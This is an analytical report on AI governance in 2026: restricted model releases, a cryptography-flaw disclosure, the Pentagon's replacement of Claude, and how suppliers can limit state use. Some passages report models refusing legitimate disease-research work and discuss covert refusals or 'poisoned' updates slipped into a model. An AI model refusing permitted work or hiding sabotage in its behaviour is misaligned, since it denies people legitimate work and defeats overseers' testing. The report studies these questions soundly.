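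Critics had already questioned whether a company in Anthropic's position should have this role. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responded to an essay by Amodei calling for slower development. Karpf agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Its initial public offering on November 19 raised $81 billion, the most on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped eleven days later on news of the delay.

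The rise in the share price shows that restraint can serve a company's commercial interest, so holding something back is weak evidence that the company put the public first. The caution may still have been sincere, since Anthropic gave up revenue from the launches it postponed and could hardly have counted on investors to approve. Anthropic would face a harder test if restraint hurt its business, for example if a competitor released a similar model and Anthropic lost customers to it.

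Amodei does not argue that companies should keep this discretion for good. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He has also suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre for AI standards to decide when a pause is warranted, which is similar to what Just Security proposed in April.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

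The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found raised a different problem. A company that finds a flaw in a browser can tell the browser's maker, but there is no single maker to tell about a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher. An enormous number of products use the same cipher, and it has to be replaced in all of them. Anyone who learns the details may be able to use them against everyone who has not yet switched.

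The companies told the US government first. The public found out on December 2, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had consulted those companies in assessing the danger and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

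That day, the NSA separately and more urgently called on operators and suppliers of national security systems to move immediately to newer, "post-quantum" encryption. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the accompanying guidance called for operators to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use. The agency's reason for not waiting, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. Upgrading later does not protect messages they have already collected.

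Britain confirmed the discovery a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said the discovery posed no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

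Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves on December 5. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended looking for such weaknesses by saying that finding them early gives defenders time, and that "American labs are not the only research labs".

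The US government published advice on protection without revealing the flaw and secretly informed an ally, which came close to two of the intermediate options in the VEP charter. It is unclear whether the VEP played any part. A redacted earlier version, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), expressly covered flaws that companies reported to the government, but it dealt with flaws in hardware and software products. Soghoian thinks the current process probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, the most consequential disclosure so far happened outside the government's only formal procedure for such decisions.

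Soghoian also discusses what the NSA already knew, which remains an open question. If the agency had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use, the country lost years in which it could have replaced the old methods without rushing. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is only weak evidence that the NSA didn't already know, because the agency had reasons to keep quiet.

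### What the secrecy cost

For three days, people who had not been briefed had to work out what had happened from hints. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of methods behind most web encryption. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda compared the methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Advice on protection can therefore reveal part of the secret, because people need to know what to stop using.

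Other experts urged calm. Joyce, who had presented the VEP charter in 2017, described the upgrade as a strategic priority, not an emergency. On December 3, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement two days later is compatible with this, since a weakness in an encryption method may be far from a practical way to break it. But the statement left businesses to decide how much to spend without knowing whether the weakness could be exploited in practice.

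Publishing the details would have made that decision easier, but it might also have helped hostile states attack, so there was a good case for withholding them. The case for saying so little about severity is weaker. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. He also reports that cryptographers who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so these independent experts could not tell the public how worried to be.

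The timetables also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027, while the NCSC has kept its target of the end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems. Outsiders can't tell whether AI companies are simply able to move faster than hospitals and utilities or are acting on knowledge that those organisations lack.

Private companies are also setting some of the pace. On December 4, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the civilian standards, was still considering a faster timetable for the move to post-quantum cryptography. By then, according to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026), Google had announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, if they rely on one widely used elliptic curve. Website owners have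 to meet the browser's requirements whatever timetable NIST sets.

### Company discretion or public decision

The best argument for leaving these decisions to companies is that they can act faster than governments. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company can hold back a model on the same day that a test gives a worrying result. Under the VEP, agencies consult on flaws and have five business days to give their first response, and the process would struggle if thousands of flaws arrived in a few weeks.

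Speed matters less once a company has held the model back. A restricted release lasts for months, and the companies knew about the cryptographic weaknesses for some time before the public did. Others therefore have enough time to help decide who gets access and who receives a warning.

Companies also have expertise that governments lack, and the agencies relied partly on the companies that found the December threat to assess it. But technical expertise cannot settle whether an American bank should get a model before a foreign hospital, or how much risk the public should bear so that an intelligence agency can keep a secret. Those are choices between people's interests, and nobody elected Anthropic to make them. This is the strongest part of Just Security's argument, and it applies even if the company always chooses well.

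The conflict-of-interest argument is more evenly balanced. Anthropic sells the models it restricts. Two of its Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early access may have given them an advantage over competitors that were left out. But the NSA also has a conflict, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. The government at least has a written procedure that involves the Commerce and State departments, though the procedure is secret, easy to change and may not apply to mathematics.

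Unfairness to other countries is an objection to both arrangements. Anthropic chose American partners for Glasswing. The US government passed the December findings to Britain through intelligence channels, while many other countries, whose banks and hospitals use the same encryption, had only press releases to rely on. Moving the decision from a company to the US government would give Americans a say in it, but no one else.

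The case for public authority is therefore much stronger over decisions to release a dangerous model than over decisions to withhold one. A company may not be able to correct the mistake of releasing too much, particularly if it has published the weights. If it holds back too much, it can release more later, although people without access remain exposed in the meantime. A regulator with the power Just Security describes could guard against excessive release without hindering a developer that wants to wait.

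## How far do armed forces depend on commercial AI?

The US military uses commercial AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and propose targets, and a private company owns its best-known targeting system. In 2026, during a war, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude. Before then, outsiders could only guess how badly the military would manage without one of its AI suppliers.

### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

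The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Its first task was to train software to recognise objects such as vehicles and buildings. Google supplied some of the technology, but more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and that June the company announced it would not renew its contract.

Palantir, an American company whose software combines and searches large collections of data, took over much of the work. The Pentagon seems to have lost little when Google left, since Maven was still new and few units relied on it. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which military headquarters use to follow a battle and choose targets. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

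Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied one early user of Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). With Maven, about 20 people in the corps could do targeting work comparable to what a cell of some 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes largely from exercises, so it may overstate what the software can do. But if it is even roughly right, a headquarters that lost Maven could not make up for the loss by adding a few analysts.

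### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven starts with data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. Computer vision programs, which recognise patterns in images, mark anything that looks like a tank, a ship or a missile launcher. The software then puts these detections on a shared map, next to the positions of friendly forces and other intelligence about the same place.

An analyst checks a detection against the other sources. If it appears to be a legitimate target, the analyst nominates it, and the nomination goes through a series of checks and approvals. The software can suggest which available aircraft or weapon could reach the target. A commander decides whether to attack, and any order goes to a unit.

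The language model does a different job from the computer vision programs. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software and working more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no connection to weapons. According to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, Pentagon officials similarly told CBS News that Claude summarised long reports for analysts, organised logistics data and looked for gaps in supply chains.

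In other accounts, the model's role is closer to the decision to strike. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. Both sets of accounts can be true, because a model that cannot fire weapons can still affect what gets hit if an analyst relies on its summary to decide which of several hundred sites deserves attention.

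Palantir owns the Maven software, and the government pays to use it. The government owns the intelligence that goes into it, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it would need to monitor the performance of proprietary AI systems. Without such data, the Pentagon would also struggle to judge whether a competitor's product was better.

### What the Pentagon has bought

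In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) by The Intercept. The news site sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

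The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. Under all four agreements, the companies can receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, they comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, run simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of their own future models. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that direct operations.

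The Pentagon therefore relies on the sellers for some of the knowledge it needs to buy well. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the developers' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to stress dangers that suit the companies. Officials can protect themselves a little by comparing what four competitors tell them about whose model is best, but all four have an interest in the military adopting AI quickly.

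The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for the defence work of nine notable AI firms, including companies that own large stakes in the Pentagon's suppliers. That is well under one percent of a US defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars. But spending is a poor guide to dependence, because a cheap component can be hard to replace.

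Far more people use GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In its May 2026 announcement, the department said more than 1.3 million of its roughly three million personnel had used the platform, including anyone who tried it once. By September it also offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

An official interviewed in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) could do four hours' worth of government work in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. GenAI.mil did not let this official build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. Limits like these make the platform less useful but also easier to give up, because someone who only types questions into a chat window can switch to a different one.

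The classified agreements of May 2026 matter more for operations. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of these companies had active contracts and that formal contracts with others would follow. The department did not disclose what it was paying.

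### Use in Venezuela and Iran

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The model's role in the raid is not public.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, a day after Hegseth announced that he would bar Anthropic as a supplier. US forces kept using Maven with Claude extensively, as Tangermann noted the following week in *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

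That is one target every 86 seconds on average. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, so nobody can work out from this figure how long a person spent on each. Nor can anyone tell from it how much Claude contributed and how much came from the computer vision programs, the map or the planners. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the first-day strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

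### Three tests of dependence

Three things determine how far an army depends on a supplier: how many companies could do the job at the required level of secrecy, how long a switch would take, and what the army would lose in the meantime. Daily use alone doesn't show dependence, because an army can use a product every day and still be able to replace it overnight. The replacement of Claude is unusually good evidence on all three because the Pentagon had to make the switch.

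Until early March 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services had announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to defence and intelligence agencies in an environment certified for secret information. Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reported that xAI had just signed an agreement for classified use of Grok, but that sources doubted it was a like-for-like substitute for Claude. Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems.

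The shortage had more to do with approvals than with technology. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that competing models were "just behind", and several developers could have supplied something useful if the Pentagon had cleared their models earlier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, later admitted that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

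By September, users of Maven had tried both ChatGPT and Grok, so the Pentagon had gone from one language model to at least two in about six months. The choice of models is narrower than the May list suggests, since Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there mainly to provide cloud computing, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. These companies can make it easier to run someone else's model, but they are not four more developers at the level of OpenAI or Google.

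### How long the switch took

Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products on February 27, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. A March 6 memo ordered the products removed within 180 days, a period that ended at the start of September.

Installing a different model is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Integration and approval take longer, because each connection to other software needs separate work and the replacement must pass security reviews before anyone may use it on a classified network. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

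The Pentagon also had to choose replacements for Anthropic's models. It began testing rival models with 25 "power users" at the start of March, as The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reported, and was still testing in late May. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran.

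On September 10, after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. On October 5, an official told the BBC that the department had "stopped using Anthropic's products". That was 213 days after the memo, which had allowed 180. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) notes that nobody has explained the delay.

The switch took seven months, during a war and a lawsuit, and the Pentagon had little reason to rush the last few systems. It might have finished sooner with more determination. The switch could also have taken longer if Hegseth had not made the removal a personal priority, since few software projects get that kind of attention.

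Organisations that had built less around Claude moved away from it faster. Ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing it within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, said in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) that it depended on no single vendor of language models. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that his service would use Maven without Claude. Maven evidently has some value without Claude, though his remark doesn't show how much.

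### What users lost

The clearest losses were in ordinary office work and programming. Officials told Air Force Times that staff had gone back to doing some tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers had used Claude Code widely and were frustrated to lose it. One official called the change wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Another senior official sympathised with the programmers but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

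Kahn worried about a less visible loss, that of users' experience with a model's mistakes. People who use a model for months learn which of its answers need a second look, but a new model makes different mistakes. For a while, they may check for errors that Claude used to make and miss those of its replacement. This would matter most in intelligence work, where a wrong summary may look as convincing as a correct one. No public evidence shows whether this happened.

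Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and gave no measurements, so his word alone is not enough to establish this. But the claim is plausible because models improve quickly, and a version of ChatGPT from the summer could easily outperform a version of Claude that had been on a classified network since the winter.

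Nobody has reported that a military operation stopped for lack of Claude. The main reason is probably that the Pentagon kept using it even after calling it a danger to national security. Former officials and contractors, most of them speaking anonymously, told the BBC that Claude helped with intelligence and with operations against Iran until late September.

It could do this because Anthropic could not switch off the copies it had handed over, and Amodei had promised to help with a smooth transition. OpenAI has kept more control over its models. The Pentagon has more suppliers than before, but a sudden break with one of them could be harder to manage than the break with Anthropic.

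### What remains uncertain

Michael and the BBC's sources disagree about the use of Claude in Maven, the most important system. Michael said on September 10 that all the work in Maven had moved to other models "months ago", but Genbeta, drawing on the BBC's report, says Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the deadline. Different commands may have switched at different times, or Michael may have meant that Claude was no longer the main model. Either would explain part of the disagreement, but neither side has given enough detail to tell.

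The disagreement affects estimates of how long the military would need to replace a model again. If Maven had moved off Claude by early summer, the Pentagon replaced the model in its main targeting system within a few months and was slow only with its other systems. If Maven still used Claude in late September, the hardest system to switch took the longest, and seven months is a fair estimate for next time.

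Michael's 90 percent is also hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting, which could have been users, software connections or computing work. The remaining 10 percent may have included the work that was hardest to move. A former official told the BBC that such tools are "not plug and play" and that removing them would be painful, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026).

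### The Pentagon as a strong buyer

The same events also support a more reassuring reading, in which the state has the upper hand. The Pentagon lost its only language model for classified work, but within weeks competitors were offering to replace it. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Hegseth announced the ban, and Google and xAI followed. Smaller firms benefited too. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that start-ups were suddenly taking calls from generals and wealthy investors.

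This reading is largely right about language models. Several companies make good ones, the models accept the same plain-language instructions, and the Pentagon can now move work from one to another. Michael's policy of using several makes sense even if every supplier behaves perfectly, because the best model changes every few months.

The Pentagon's strength, however, comes from attractions other than money, such as prestige and influence in Washington, and from its willingness, which it has just shown, to punish a company that refuses. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth less than one percent of the company's annual revenue, which Axios put at $14 billion in February.

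Competition among suppliers protects the Pentagon only if they do not all refuse the same thing. More than 875 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Malwarebytes' *Pentagon ditches Anthropic AI over security risk and OpenAI takes over* (2026). Their employers signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. But in 2018, protests by fewer than one in twenty Google employees pushed the company out of Project Maven, so a future protest might succeed.

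The argument is weakest for Maven itself. The Pentagon could replace Claude fairly easily because Palantir's software stayed in place and a new model could fit into it. Replacing Palantir would mean rebuilding the map, the approval process and the connections to the sensors, and retraining their users. No one has tried this, but it would almost certainly take longer than seven months. As Maven becomes able to run more models, the military depends less on any one AI developer and more on Palantir.

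The Pentagon does not always make its suppliers compete. It has favoured flexible contracts called Other Transaction Authority agreements, which avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that these agreements are also perfect for sweetheart deals.

### NATO's version of Maven

In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven from the same supplier, called Maven Smart System NATO, for the command that runs its military operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from when it set out its requirements, making it one of the fastest in its history. The Pentagon was also given about six months to remove a single model from its own systems. NATO has not had to stop using Maven, so it has not tested how long that would take.

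Both organisations rely on Palantir for the central software, but in a dispute with the company the US government could use American law, including the Defense Production Act, while NATO would have only its contract. A European member that fell out with Washington would also have to consider that a company under US jurisdiction supplies the system that shows its commanders the battlefield. That member could keep its own maps, data and trained staff as a fallback, but it would then be paying for two systems and using the better one less.

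## How can a supplier limit what a state does?

A supplier that objects to what a government does with its product can cut off the service, restrict where it works, monitor its use, withhold the next version, train a model to refuse certain tasks, or write limits into the contract. The first three need a live connection between the supplier and the product. Anthropic's Claude Gov has no such connection once it runs inside a classified network, so it is a good test of what a developer can still do without one.

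### Cutting off service

A company that runs its own product can stop serving a customer. Anthropic stopped serving firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue as a result.

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to part of Israel's armed forces. On August 6 the Guardian had reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Amnesty International identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, and describes a system that could replay and analyse millions of calls. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*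 that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

Smith wrote that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He did not name the unit.

Microsoft's decision came 50 days after the article, when there may have been little left to stop. The unit appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the article. The Guardian's sources, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, but neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed. Microsoft could refuse to take part in the surveillance but probably could not end it, and it continued to supply the ministry with other products.

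Anthropic could not have done even that much to the Pentagon, because it cannot shut down a copy of Claude that it has handed over. A cloud company running the data centre might be able to, but Anthropic would then depend on it to act.

### Limiting where the service works

SpaceX's limits on Starlink in Ukraine are the best-known example of a supplier restricting a military service by location. The case is directly relevant to AI because SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026 and has agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

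The first published account of the Crimea episode was wrong in an important detail. In a 2023 excerpt from his biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that during a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet, Musk secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk objected, and Isaacson withdrew the claim. CNN and the Washington Post then corrected their reports (Snopes, 2023).

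In Isaacson's corrected version, the Ukrainians wrongly believed that coverage reached Crimea. They asked Musk to enable it, and he refused. Isaacson had thought that Musk set this policy on the night of the attack. In a later post, which KTVZ reproduced, Isaacson wrote that Musk now said he had only reaffirmed an earlier policy. Musk said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", Fortune (2023) reported.

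The corrected accounts still differ on whether coverage near Crimea was turned off. According to The Washington Post's correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, Musk disabled it before the attack began. Musk said, in a statement in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing. Either way, Ukraine apparently did not know that it was sending its drones into an area without coverage.

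In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region in autumn 2022. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, the area lay near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. RBC-Ukraine, citing the same investigation, reported that SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

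If Reuters is right, soldiers at Kherson lost service in the middle of a battle, whereas off Crimea Musk declined to extend it. The evidence for Kherson is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources, while Musk himself has confirmed the Crimea refusal.

An AI developer can also limit where its model runs. OpenAI, for example, has a policy of keeping its models off hardware in the field. This is fairly easy to enforce, because the company only has to avoid handing over a copy. A drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a distant data centre. But the policy does not stop someone from using a model in that data centre to help choose the drone's target beforehand.

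Inside a classified network, the customer decides which offices and commands can reach the model. Anthropic cannot cut off access by location there, as a satellite operator can by withholding its signal, so any limit on where the model is used has to be another term in the contract.

### Watching how the customer uses it

A supplier needs monitoring to know when to use its other powers, though monitoring alone does not stop anything. Anthropic can monitor the commercial version of Claude. On Claude Gov, a safeguard records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them, and the safeguard cannot block a request or change the model's answer. The scores could help the Pentagon supervise its own staff if someone there reads them.

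Some suppliers choose not to look at all the customer data they could access. Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so during its review it did not open the Israeli ministry's files and examined only its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under those commitments. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy may therefore learn about a serious breach of its terms from a newspaper.

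A developer that can't see how its model is used can still ask, but asking can damage the customer's trust. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about the use of Claude in the Venezuela raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, later wrote that the episode had "raised material doubts" about whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

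OpenAI says its arrangement lets it check that nobody crosses its limits. The public cannot test this claim, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment in the contract papers that The Intercept obtained. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about what those companies can see, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

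### Withholding the next model

Anthropic can improve Claude Gov only by supplying a new model, so it can always withhold the next one, even from a customer whose network it cannot reach.

If a supplier withholds a successor model, the customer's old copy keeps working as before, so the customer loses nothing at first. The loss grows as other models improve. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and an ageing model would probably have remained useful for most of that time. Withholding a successor would hurt the customer far more if no other company could offer a comparable model.

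The government's lawyers came to see new versions as the main danger. On March 17, 2026, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government then told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it feared Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern". The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic's influence over new versions was a risk and remarked that the military could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

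### Training a model to refuse

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals stay with the model wherever it runs. No one at the company has to see the request or send a signal. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes two forms of this. Anthropic has blocked Claude outright from certain tasks, including helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. It also trains Claude on a written constitution of broader principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

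Broad restrictions can hinder legitimate work. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals when using the commercial model. An agency that studies dangerous diseases naturally asks questions that would look alarming from an anonymous customer. The court record contains no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

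Refusals of this kind can come from the model's training or from the safeguards around it, and the difference matters much more on a classified network. A developer can adjust the safeguards around a service it runs itself, but if training causes an unwanted refusal in a classified copy, the customer may have to wait for a new model.

Anthropic's two disputed limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were purely contractual, unlike the ban on making weapons of mass destruction. One likely reason is that a request to summarise an intercepted message looks the same whether the analyst is following one suspect or a whole city, while a request for help making a nerve agent is much easier to recognise.

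The Pentagon can also reject a model that refuses too much. Before approving a new version of Claude, Pentagon testers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. They should notice an open refusal if they ask the right questions, but a hidden one that appears only in rare circumstances would be harder to find. The US District Court for the Northern District of California observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. A developer that did so would be committing sabotage, unlike one that told a customer in advance what its model would not do.

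### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has tried to reduce refusals by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit.

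OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it, and the final agreement does not contain it. But the news site had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

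It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for it, since OpenAI's own explanation depends on that request. The request may have been innocent, because military planners need a model that will answer ordinary questions about weapons, just as the disease centres needed one that would answer theirs. But a model that rarely refuses ordinary questions may also rarely refuse improper orders, and the clause as reported does not distinguish between the two. The request does show that the Pentagon saw refusals as a practical obstacle and wanted a supplier to remove them before delivery.

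### Contract terms

Contract terms cover uses that a model cannot recognise, and they apply on any network. On a classified network, however, they depend almost entirely on the customer's honesty. If an official had broken Anthropic's limits, Claude would have kept working, and Anthropic might never have found out.

A contract that requires permission in advance also doesn't technically prevent a state from acting without it. Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He described this as an approval role in military decisions. It might have been one legally, but nothing in the software would have made an officer call.

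Even so, the Pentagon spent about three months negotiating over two such limits, so it probably didn't think them meaningless. Government lawyers and contractors read contracts, and some will decline to do what a contract forbids. A written limit also gives a whistleblower or a congressional committee a definite term to cite. The Pentagon may have objected mainly to the principle that a company could set such limits, but that also suggests it expected to have to honour them.

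Suppliers can drop their own rules as well. The Intercept points out that OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google abandoned its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. OpenAI now says its signed agreement with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also runs its own safeguards, so it may be able to enforce some of this, but it is less clear that it would. *Anthropic stories*, by Beadon, Moody and colleagues, quotes a transcript in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells employees who might approve of one military operation and oppose another, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

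### Vetoes, delays and promises

A supplier has a real veto when it runs the service and the customer has no ready substitute. SpaceX had such a veto off Crimea. Microsoft had the same technical power over its Israeli customer, but the customer could move its data, so withdrawing the service probably only delayed it. The Pentagon is in a similar position to that customer because it has eight suppliers for its classified networks. DW describes one of them, Reflection, as a start-up that makes open-source AI, and a supplier cannot recall open-source AI.

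Once a copy runs inside a classified network, the supplier can block a use without the customer's cooperation only if it has trained the model to refuse. This covers only tasks that the model can recognise, and the customer can choose a different model. Refusing to supply a successor gives the customer time to reconsider or find another supplier. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were promises by the Pentagon. A developer that wants more than a promise has to secure it before handing over a copy, while it can still insist on running the model itself.

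## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

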